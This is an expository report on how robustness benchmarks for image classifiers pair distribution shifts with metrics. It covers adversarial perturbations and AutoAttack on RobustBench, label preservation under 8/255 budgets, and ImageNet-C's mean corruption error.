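# How robustness benchmarks pair distribution shifts with metrics

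## What a robustness benchmark consists of

A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how well a machine-learning model keeps working when its inputs change. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness as a trained model's capacity to maintain reliable predictions "under specified changes in its input data". A model can cope well with blur but badly with an unfamiliar background, so a claim of robustness means little until somebody specifies the change and how its effect is measured.

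Developers usually collect one body of data, train a model on most of it and test it on the rest. Because the test data closely resemble the training data, this kind of testing tends to miss failures on different data. In use, the model has to handle fog, cheaper cameras, new places and sometimes deliberate attempts to make it fail. A *distribution shift* is a difference of this kind between the data a model now faces and the data from its training or normal testing.

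Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) recount in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that speech researchers studied everyday noise early, giving street noise, background chatter and wind more attention than deliberate attacks. In image classification, attacks got most of the attention, and papers often used "robustness" to mean resistance to attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to cover ordinary damage such as noise, blur and bad weather, and their paper has the clearest statement of how testing with such damage differs from testing with attacks.

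### The parts

A robustness benchmark usually tests a classifier, a function *f* that takes an image *x* and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifier's accuracy is the share of images for which *f(x)* matches the correct label *y*.

A benchmark also needs a *clean test set* of ordinary, unshifted images. Some of a model's errors on shifted images would have happened without the shift, and the clean score is needed to tell how many. Most clean test sets come from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), describes the yearly contest that made ImageNet the field's standard test and drew entrants from more than fifty institutions. The version in general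 use has 1,000 classes, roughly 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images, all taken from the web and labelled by paid online workers. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) notes that many ImageNet pictures show several of the listed objects at once, so even a person would have difficulty approaching a perfect score.

The comparison must also use the same classes on both test sets. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in odd positions and settings, shares only 113 classes with ImageNet. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues therefore compare a model's ObjectNet accuracy with its accuracy on the matching ImageNet classes.

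The designer picks a family of changes to the test data and a rule that turns the model's answers into a score. These form a *shift-metric pair*, and changing either one gives a different test. Hendrycks and Dietterich score ImageNet-C by mean corruption error, which divides a model's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, uses the same kind of corrupted images but averages the accuracy.

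### Keeping the correct label correct

This kind of benchmark only works if the change to the image doesn't change the correct label. If noise completely hides a frog, a model's failure to answer "frog" shouldn't count as an error. The definition of an adversarial perturbation in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires the altered image to have the same true label as the original.

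Designers use different methods to keep the true label the same, depending on the kind of change. For attacks, they keep the change small. Croce and colleagues take size limits from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label "should stay the same", but a numerical limit doesn't guarantee that it will. In an experiment in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), researchers altered images so that the right answer would change, measuring the size of each change by the number of pixels that differed. Forty people then judged the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 images, and on the old label for only 34. A classifier that kept the old label for those 55 images would appear stable but be wrong on all of them.

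Strong synthetic corruptions can also hide or change what an image shows. *SwordBench* (2026) omits the highest of ImageNet-C's five severity levels because the corruption often obscures the object. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) excludes zoom blur and motion blur because they may change an image's meaning.

Newly collected photographs have no old label to preserve, so people have to label them and check the labels. Taori and colleagues restrict their main comparisons to test sets that humans have thoroughly reviewed. They also cite an experiment in which people did about as well on ImageNetV2, a new test set made by repeating ImageNet's procedure, as on the original test images. This is better evidence than a size limit, because if the model's accuracy drops and people's doesn't, lost or ambiguous labels are an unlikely explanation.

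### Attacker, program, world

Benchmarks fall into three settings according to who or what produces the change.

*Adversarial perturbations* are small changes to an input that an attacker chooses to make a given model err. Because the attacker tailors the changes to each model, two models under test generally face different images. Croce and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the model.

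*Synthetic corruptions* are changes, such as Gaussian noise or fog, that a program makes to existing images without regard to any model. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption at five severities, so every classifier is tested on the same 75 versions of each validation image.

To capture *natural shifts*, researchers collect new, unaltered images that differ from the old ones in time, place, camera, viewpoint or style. This takes more work than corrupting existing images. As Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) point out in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, someone has to find images that existing datasets don't cover and then label them, whereas a corrupted image keeps its original label.

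Published taxonomies often divide distribution shifts into just two categories, but they use different criteria. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* separates adversarial from non-adversarial changes, which groups simulated fog with real fog. Taori and colleagues separate synthetic from natural shifts, which groups simulated fog with attacks. Both distinctions are worth keeping because the first marks whether anybody is trying to cause an error and the second marks whether the test images are real.

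A few benchmarks fit more than one setting. *CNS-Bench* (2025) lists rendering software and text-to-image models among the sources of test images. Those images are new, like fresh photographs, but a program made them. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that its makers kept because a particular ResNet-50 network had misclassified them. Taori and colleagues count it as natural, which is fair because the pixels are unaltered, though the selection depended on a model.

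### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of clean images and their labels, and $C$ is the set of corruptions. The formula gives the share of images that the classifier still gets right under each corruption *c*, averaged over the corruptions.

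For attacks they give a common formulation that replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

A pattern of changes $\delta$ is added to the pixels, and its size $\|\delta\|_p$ must not exceed a small budget *b*. The score is the accuracy under the most damaging pattern within that budget. The subscript *p* determines how size is measured. Under the most widely studied choice, $p=\infty$, size is the largest change to any single colour value. Croce and colleagues set *b* to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

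Read literally, the second formula has the attacker choose one pattern and apply it to every image. Adversarial benchmarks normally let the attacker choose afresh for each image. Croce and colleagues accordingly define *robust accuracy* as the share of images that a classifier gets right under all the allowed perturbations:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every allowed } \delta\big)$$

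This version is stricter, sometimes enormously so, as a small example shows.

If a benchmark permits ten changes to a photograph of a dog, and exactly one makes the classifier label it "cat", the classifier's average accuracy on that photograph is 0.9. Its worst-case accuracy is 0, because an attacker would use the change that causes the error.

Now take 100 photographs and two classifiers. Classifier A has one such weak spot on every photograph, spread evenly, so that each of the ten changes fools it on ten photographs. Classifier B fails on ten photographs whatever the change and never fails on the other ninety. Each gives 900 right answers out of 1,000, an average of 90%. B's robust accuracy is also 90%, and A's is zero. (If the attacker had to use one change for all the photographs, A would score 90% as well.)

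The right metric depends on where the changes to the inputs come from. Changes in weather aren't chosen to cause errors, so average performance is a natural metric for an outdoor camera. A high average offers no protection against someone who gains from an error and can try changes until one works.

To compute an average, the designer also has to choose a weight for each change, whereas a worst case requires only a definition of which changes are allowed. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula, the weights are meant to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but ImageNet-C weights its 15 corruption types equally, which can only roughly approximate those frequencies. Adding ten harmless changes to the dog's list raises its average from 90% to 95% but leaves its worst case at zero.

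Real classifiers behave much like A. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and got a clean accuracy of 94.85%. Under random noise of up to 8/255, sampled 100 times for each test image, the network kept 97.64% of its correct answers. Its accuracy was 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, because a search can find the harmful directions that random noise almost always misses.

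In the same experiment, which network scores better against noise depends on which images are counted. Zhang and colleagues also trained the network on attacked images, a defence known as adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell to 83.83%, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 46.34%, and 99.63% of the network's correct answers stayed correct under the noise. That last figure is higher than the ordinary network's, but it leaves out images that the network got wrong to begin with, because Zhang and colleagues see no merit in being consistently wrong. Over all test images, as in Hendrycks and Dietterich's average, the ordinary network does better, at about 93% to 84%. These two estimates multiply each network's clean accuracy by the share of correct answers it kept, and ignore the occasional wrong answer that noise happens to fix.

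Some measures fall between average-case and worst-case robustness. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) sets a tolerance $\rho$ and requires the classifier to be right on an image under at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of the changes. The dog photograph passes at a tolerance of 0.1 and fails at 0.05. Zhang and colleagues also applied this test to the ordinary ResNet-18. Of the images it had classified correctly, 95.04% passed at a tolerance of 0.1 and 89.82% at 0.01. Even requiring 99% reliability under noise is much weaker than requiring that no harmful change exist.

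Comparisons between published average-case and worst-case scores are usually less controlled than the one in *PRBench*, where the noise is small, like the perturbations in attacks. The corruptions in ImageNet-C are often visible, so comparing an ImageNet-C score with a robust accuracy changes both the family of inputs and the scoring rule.

### Two meanings of "natural corruption"

Terminology in this area is unsettled, and the term "natural corruptions" is confusing. Laugros and colleagues use it for shifts that arise in real applications, as opposed to modelled transformations of existing images. Their examples include ObjectNet, artistic renderings of ImageNet's classes and a set of hand-drawn sketches, none of which is corrupted in the everyday sense.

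Other papers use "natural corruption" for computer-generated imitations of natural effects. *RESBev* (2026), on camera systems for driving, tests seven "natural corruptions". Its fog comes from a scattering model with a density setting, its snow is an overlay of randomly generated flakes, and its "camera crash" blanks out some of the six camera views. Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, report a 3% gain against "natural corruption", also measured on programmed corruptions. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) classifies ImageNet-C as natural corruption too. The term "natural robustness" is also ambiguous, since *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on the EU's AI Act, applies it to noise and to distribution shift generally.

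So a paper can truthfully report better robustness to natural corruption without testing any new photographs. From here on, *synthetic corruption* means programmed damage to existing images, however lifelike, and *natural shift* means a shift found in unmodified, newly collected data. Where a source uses the term "natural corruption", this report uses whichever of these two terms fits what was done to the images.

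### From one score to another

No benchmark covers every shift that a model will meet, so people use a score on one pairing of shift and metric as a sign of how the model would do under other shifts. Synthetic corruptions often stand in for natural shifts because they cost much less to produce. Laugros and colleagues warn that this inference is not guaranteed to hold, since a model that tolerates changes of colour may not tolerate changes of background. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found "often little to no transfer" of robustness from synthetic to natural shifts.

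A classifier that is better on clean images tends to be better on shifted ones too, so raw agreement between two benchmarks doesn't settle how much a score on one shift-metric pair can be used to infer about the others. Taori and colleagues therefore look at *effective robustness*, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

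## Adversarial perturbations and worst-case accuracy

Measuring resistance to attack requires a *threat model*, which specifies what changes an attacker may make to an image and what the attacker knows about the classifier. Croce and colleagues use a *white-box* threat model, in which the attacker can inspect the whole classifier, and allow any perturbation up to a fixed size. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of realistic size, so leaderboard scores are estimates whose reliability depends on the attacks used.

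### Norms and budgets

A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 by 32 pixels, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation $\delta$ is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. RobustBench measures its size with one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

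An L-infinity budget limits the change to each value separately. Under a budget of 8/255, a pixel with red 120, green 200 and blue 64 on the 0-to-255 scale can end up with red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 192 to 208 and blue from 56 to 72. The attacker can change every pixel this way at once, so even a small budget allows many different perturbations.

The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the perturbation, so bounding it limits the total change. RobustBench's L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is enough to change one colour value by half its range or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps each. Moving every value by eight steps gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Some perturbations are within the budget for one norm but exceed it for the other, so a robust accuracy means little without its norm and budget. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues use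 a smaller L-infinity budget of 4/255.

### Why the score is a bound

Even if colour values could change only in whole steps, a budget of 8/255 would allow up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, or roughly $10^{3780}$ versions of one small image. There are more efficient methods than trying them all, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Exact methods become infeasible as networks grow.

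So attackers search. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random allowed perturbation and improves it step by step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a step that amounts to

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L\big)\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Its gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which changing each colour value slightly raises the loss. The search moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection then cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. With Bartoldson and colleagues' step size of 2/255, a value that starts unchanged reaches the 8/255 limit after four steps in the same direction.

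If an attack finds a perturbation that causes an error, the classifier is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running it on the altered image. If the attack fails, there may be no such perturbation, or the attack may have missed one. The share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

Certification works from the other side. A certified method tries to prove, image by image, that no allowed perturbation changes the right answer. A completed proof settles the matter, but a failed one leaves it open, so the share of proved images is a lower bound:

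$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

The two bounds can be very close. The designers of one small network on RobustBench proved it robust on 32.24% of the test images, and it still classified 32.64% correctly under attack, which leaves only 40 images in 10,000 undecided. However, the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, so it misclassifies most unperturbed images. For networks not trained with certification in mind, the lower bound is often far too low to be useful, and Croce and colleagues rank models by the upper bound alone.

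### AutoAttack

A model's accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, so ranking by that number rewards anyone who tests a defence with a weak attack. Croce and colleagues found that the robust accuracies reported for several published defences were far higher than those measured with better attacks. RobustBench therefore runs the same package, AutoAttack, on every entry. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

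The first is PGD with a step size that adjusts automatically, since a badly chosen step size is a common reason for a search to fail. It tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers are usually trained to minimise.

The second is the same search with a different loss. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class and answers with the highest. The *difference of logits ratio* compares the true class's lead over its best rival with the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

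$$\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

With scores of 9 for the true class and 7 and 4 for the next two, the ratio is (9 − 7)/(9 − 4) = 0.4, and the attack changes the input to push it below zero. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes neither the ratio nor the classifier's answers, but it can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss so small that a computer rounds it to zero. A model that withstands the cross-entropy attack only because its scores are large therefore has no such protection against the attack that uses the ratio.

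The third attack, targeted FAB, picks a wrong class and searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model predict it. If that perturbation fits within the budget, the image counts as misclassified.

The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that help, based only on the model's outputs. It is included because the other three attacks can fail on models with misleading gradients.

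Croce and colleagues demonstrate the first two attacks in the RobustBench documentation, using 50 images and an adversarially trained network. The network classified 46 images correctly before the attacks, 27 after the first, and 26 (52%) after the second. Its accuracy under plain PGD had been 58%.

DEEPSEC, an older benchmark, averaged over its attacks instead of taking the worst case, which Croce and colleagues list among its shortcomings.

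### Which models RobustBench admits

A fixed set of attacks is only reliable for models on which those attacks can work. RobustBench therefore imposes three restrictions.

An admitted model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. Some defences round the input to a few coarse levels, so a tiny change usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. Harmful perturbations may still exist, but a zero gradient gives a gradient-based search no direction in which to look for them. Attacks that don't use gradients are weaker. Testers can instead replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, but they have to do this separately for each defence.

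The model must also be deterministic. If it adds random noise as it runs, the gradients become noisy and the search works less well. Robust accuracy also becomes harder to define, because the same image may be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Researchers usually average over many runs, but this isn't always enough. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes how defences that clean up images with a random diffusion process collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

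Finally, the model is not allowed to solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because an attacker would have to trace gradients back through the whole optimisation loop, which is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard towards the kinds of model that AutoAttack handles well, since randomness can bring real robustness and some certified defences depend on it. They restricted entry to keep scores reliable, and say they will relax the rules if standard tests for the excluded models appear.

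Without such rules, the designer of a defence often designs its test as well. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a classifier that compares an image with class prototypes, which it partly recomputes from each batch of images. A small change to the input can abruptly switch the prototypes, and standard gradient attacks stop working. Wang therefore built a new protocol that finds perturbations on several substitute models and combines them with AutoAttack. This is responsible, but readers can't compare the resulting score directly with one from AutoAttack alone.

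### From 52.4% to 7.4%

A defence can satisfy all three restrictions and still make AutoAttack overestimate its robustness. Xiao and colleagues' *k-winners-take-all* keeps only the largest activations in a network layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the input can change which activations are kept, so the gradient at one input is a poor predictor of the network's output at nearby inputs.

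Xiao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%. Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, accounted for more than ten points of that drop after the gradient-based attacks had finished. This was odd, because an attacker who can inspect the whole network shouldn't do worse than one who can't. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients were misleading and ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, which lowered robust accuracy to 7.40%. That figure is still an upper bound. According to the leaderboard's note on this entry, a separate evaluation of a different network with the same defence gave 0.16%.

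After this case, Croce and colleagues added a warning flag to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points (about 20 images in a test set of 10,000) beyond the gradient-based attacks. A flagged model needs an *adaptive* attack, designed for that particular defence. The flag catches one pattern of failure and would miss a defence that caused all four attacks to overestimate its robustness equally.

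The leaderboard also has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved. For most entries it matches AutoAttack or differs by a few hundredths of a point. The exceptions in the April 2026 lists show where the standard test falls short:

| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known attack | What lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | More random starts for Square Attack |
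| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | Perturbations made for the model it was built on |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | A gradient approximation for the added component |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | The same approximation |

MeanSparse is a component added to a finished network. Adding it to a CIFAR-10 network that scores 73.71% raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 1.6 points, but under the adapted attack the modified network is 0.6 points worse than the original. Gains of this size are typical of recent progress on the leaderboard, so an entry's rank can depend on whether anyone has tested it with an attack adapted to it.

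On 2 April 2026, the original network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and it still led on 22 May. The adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same list. Under the L2 budget of 0.5, the leader in May had 95.54% clean and 84.97% robust accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten and is much harder. Its leader in early April had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% accuracy under the best known attack.

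### Whether 8/255 preserves the label

For the score of 73.71%, 100% is the wrong target if some of the allowed perturbations change the correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend, which levelled off near 90% robust accuracy however much computing they assumed. This unexplained limit led them to look for perturbations that change the correct label.

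To find out why, they examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 each classified the altered images. An image counted as valid if two of the four named its original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. Some of these no longer showed anything clearly. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and a majority of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed which object the image showed.

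People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so the poor resolution of CIFAR-10 can't be the whole explanation. Assuming that people would correctly classify every image the network got right, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy at 90.46% over the full attacked test set, close to the ceiling they had extrapolated. The agreement is suggestive, but they extrapolated far beyond any network they trained, and their panel of three raters from the research team was small and not very independent.

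On these figures, 8/255 preserves the label for most images but fails for about 7% of the test set, at least when the attack targets this network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations made for a robust network fooled people more easily than those made for an ordinary one. Patterns that people barely notice can fool an ordinary network, but fooling a robust one may require changing what the picture appears to show. If so, 8/255 will fail to preserve the label for more images as networks become more robust.

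Their remedy is to remove the invalid images, which raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. This makes the comparison between that network and humans fairer, but it also makes the test set depend on one model's weaknesses. A different network would face different altered images, and different ones would be invalid.

### Whether such perturbations are realistic

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) also object to the 8/255 budget. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, they argue that AutoAttack at this budget alters images so strongly that a simple filter would stop most attacks before they reached the classifier.

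Their filter converts an image, or the network's internal response to it, into spatial frequencies and then uses a standard statistical classifier to decide whether somebody has tampered with it. They measure an attack by the share of images on which it both fools the network and escapes detection:

$$\text{success under defence}=\text{success rate}\times\text{share of attacks the detector misses}$$

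On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled Lorenz and colleagues' network every time, but a random forest detector that saw only the images caught all of its perturbations. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two older attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that works, also fooled the network every time, and 53.33% and 42.67% of their perturbations, respectively, escaped the detector. Those detection rates are not much better than chance. Lorenz and colleagues also tested smaller perturbation budgets and larger images. AutoAttack generally became easier to detect as resolution increased, while the two older attacks remained hard to detect.

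The experiment shows that an attack can fool a classifier and still be detected. It is weaker evidence against the benchmark, because it tested only undefended networks, which can be fooled by changes much smaller than 8/255. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner stop at that smaller change, whereas AutoAttack can use the whole budget because its scoring doesn't favor smaller changes. RobustBench is meant to compare defended networks, on which small changes often fail. In addition, none of the attacks was set up to evade the detector, and a white-box attacker who knew about it could search for changes that fool both the classifier and the detector.

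Another reply is that 8/255 is a standard for comparing defences, not a forecast of what attackers will do. Because the budget comes from earlier papers, new defences are tested the same way as old ones. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in use. RobustBench's maintainers also list purposes that have little to do with attackers, such as making networks easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks. This justifies having a common budget, but it doesn't show that models would rank in the same order under a different one.

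### One budget or a whole curve

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested whether the order holds. Instead of fixing a budget and asking whether an attack succeeds, they use attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. If $d(x)$ is the smallest size found for image $x$, then robust accuracy at any budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of the $n$ test images whose distance exceeds it:

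$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x)>\varepsilon\big]$$

Suppose a model has five test images. It misclassifies one without any attack, and the smallest perturbations that cause errors on the others are 3, 6, 9 and 12 steps out of 255. These distances determine its robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, which is 80% at zero, 60% at four steps, 40% at eight and 20% at ten.

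Two models' accuracy curves can cross, so which model ranks higher can depend on the perturbation size. If one model misclassifies every test image once the perturbation reaches 9/255, and none before that, it scores 100% at 8/255 and zero at 10/255. A second model that misclassifies half the images at 2/255 and the rest at 20/255 scores 50% at both sizes, so it ranks below the first model at 8/255 but above it at 10/255.

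Scionis and colleagues found that the rankings of real defences changed considerably with the perturbation budget. They reran AutoAttack at ten budgets on 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models. Under the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking at some point across the budgets. Under the L-infinity norm on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places.

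To compute the curves, they combined several smallest-perturbation attacks, using 17 of the models to choose how many passes through the model each attack got and holding back the other 13 for testing. With 12,000 passes, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 at the standard L2 budgets and lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. At the standard L-infinity budgets, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13, and AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger on average. For RobustBench's main test, the new attacks therefore provide accuracy at other perturbation sizes but don't tighten the score at 8/255.

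The curve also saves work when a tester compares models. More searching can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model without finishing the run.

To rank defences by a single number, Scionis and colleagues measure the area under each curve and divide it by the area for a hypothetical best defence, which on every image withstands as large a perturbation as the most robust real model for that image. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, this index ranks a network by Gowal and colleagues first, at 87.7%, ahead of one by Cui and colleagues at 83.8%. At 8/255 the order reverses, with robust accuracy of 67.9% for Cui's network and 66.7% for Gowal's. That gap is only 12 images in a sample of 1,000, but a fixed-budget leaderboard would rank the two networks by it.

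The index avoids the choice of a single budget, but it still depends on a choice to count equal changes in budget equally, up to the point where even the imaginary best defence fails on every image. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images at 8/255, and there will be more at larger budgets, where a model may get credit for keeping a label that no longer fits the image. The index also depends on which models are compared. Because all the attacks behind it use gradients, it is unreliable for a defence like k-winners-take-all. For choosing between two models, the plotted curves are more useful than either summary, provided the reader knows which budgets matter for the application.

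### Attacks outside the usual limits

Changing the norm can matter more than changing the budget. Scionis and colleagues also tested the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all colour values and so permits large changes to a few of them. These are the robust accuracies they found for three CIFAR-10 networks, each adversarially trained against different perturbations:

| Perturbations used in training | L1, budget 12 | L2, budget 0.5 | L-infinity, budget 8/255 |
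|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (Gowal and colleagues) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| L1 (Jiang and colleagues) | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity (Maini and colleagues) | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The networks also differ in design and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training perturbations. It does show that a ranking under one norm can miss a severe weakness under another. The first network is far ahead under L-infinity but nearly defenceless under L1, so it becomes the worst of the three if the attacker may choose the norm.

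A *multi-attack* benchmark counts an image only if the classifier gets it right under every attack, so the combined score can't exceed the lowest individual one. If a classifier scores 60% under each of two attacks, its combined score is 60% if both attacks cause errors on the same images, but it can be as low as 20% if they cause errors on different ones. Talluri describes one such benchmark, MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Worst-case performance was below random guessing, even where the average over attacks had improved. The worst case over so many strengths depends heavily on the strongest ones, so a designer has to make sure that an image's correct label still applies at those strengths.

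A more basic limitation of all norm-based budgets is that the size of a change in colour values is a poor measure of how different two pictures look. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values by large amounts, yet a person would hardly notice. Croce and colleagues list alternatives that researchers have tried, including small spatial distortions, colour changes and stickers that cover part of an image.

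Designers of defences can train against any attack they know about, so some benchmarks test attacks that were not used in training. Kaufmann and colleagues built ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen adversaries") to do this. Its attacks lie outside the norm limits and include adversarial versions of effects such as fog and snow. Unlike the fog in ImageNet-C, adversarial fog is optimised to do the most damage to the particular classifier being tested, so the result is still a worst-case score.

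An unforeseen-attack benchmark better reflects the situation of a developer who can't know what attackers will try, but it is harder to standardise. Each new kind of attack needs its own strength setting, and there is no common unit for determining how much fog is equivalent to 8/255. Publishing the attacks also lets later designers train against them, and the benchmark then no longer tests robustness to unforeseen attacks unless somebody checks how each entry was trained.

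## Synthetic corruptions and average-case error

Synthetic corruptions require no search for the worst case, so the score is exact for the images used. The difficulties are reducing ImageNet-C's 75 error rates to one number and deciding what a model may do before and during the test.

### The 75 test sets

ImageNet-C's 75 altered copies of the validation set amount to 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich drew the 15 corruptions from four groups:

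| Group | Corruptions | Examples of what they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice on a lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Enlarging a small image, lossy storage |

Where possible, the programs also vary the corruption within a severity level; for example, each image gets its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that the severities range "from negligible to pulverizing". They made CIFAR-10-C the same way from CIFAR-10's test images.

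### Corruption error

Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*. Its *corruption error* divides the total over the five severities by AlexNet's total, and the *mean corruption error* (mCE) averages the 15 results:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

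Papers multiply both by 100, so AlexNet always scores 100. Lower scores are better, and a network can score above 100. SqueezeNet, a small network, makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (41.8% against 43.5%) but has an mCE of 104.4. About half of the excess over 100 comes from JPEG compression, where SqueezeNet's corruption error is 134.

ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80 on Gaussian noise and 57 on brightness. AlexNet's error, averaged over the severities, is 88.6% on Gaussian noise and 56.5% on brightness. ResNet-50 therefore misclassifies about 71% of the noisy images (0.80 × 88.6%) and about 32% of the brightened ones (0.57 × 56.5%).

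Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. The division also changes how much each corruption counts. Reducing the error on brightness by one percentage point lowers the corruption error by 1/0.565, or about 1.8 points. That is nearly 1.6 times the effect of the same reduction on Gaussian noise, which lowers it by 1/0.886, or about 1.1 points.

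This weighting can reverse a ranking. Suppose two networks have the same errors, and then one cuts its error on impulse noise by 10 points while the other cuts its error on brightness by 7. The first network now has the better average accuracy, but its mCE falls by only 0.72, against 0.83 for the second, because AlexNet's error on impulse noise is 92.3%. The weights depend on which corruptions AlexNet happened to handle well, and it's hard to see why that should make an error on a bright image matter more than one on a noisy image.

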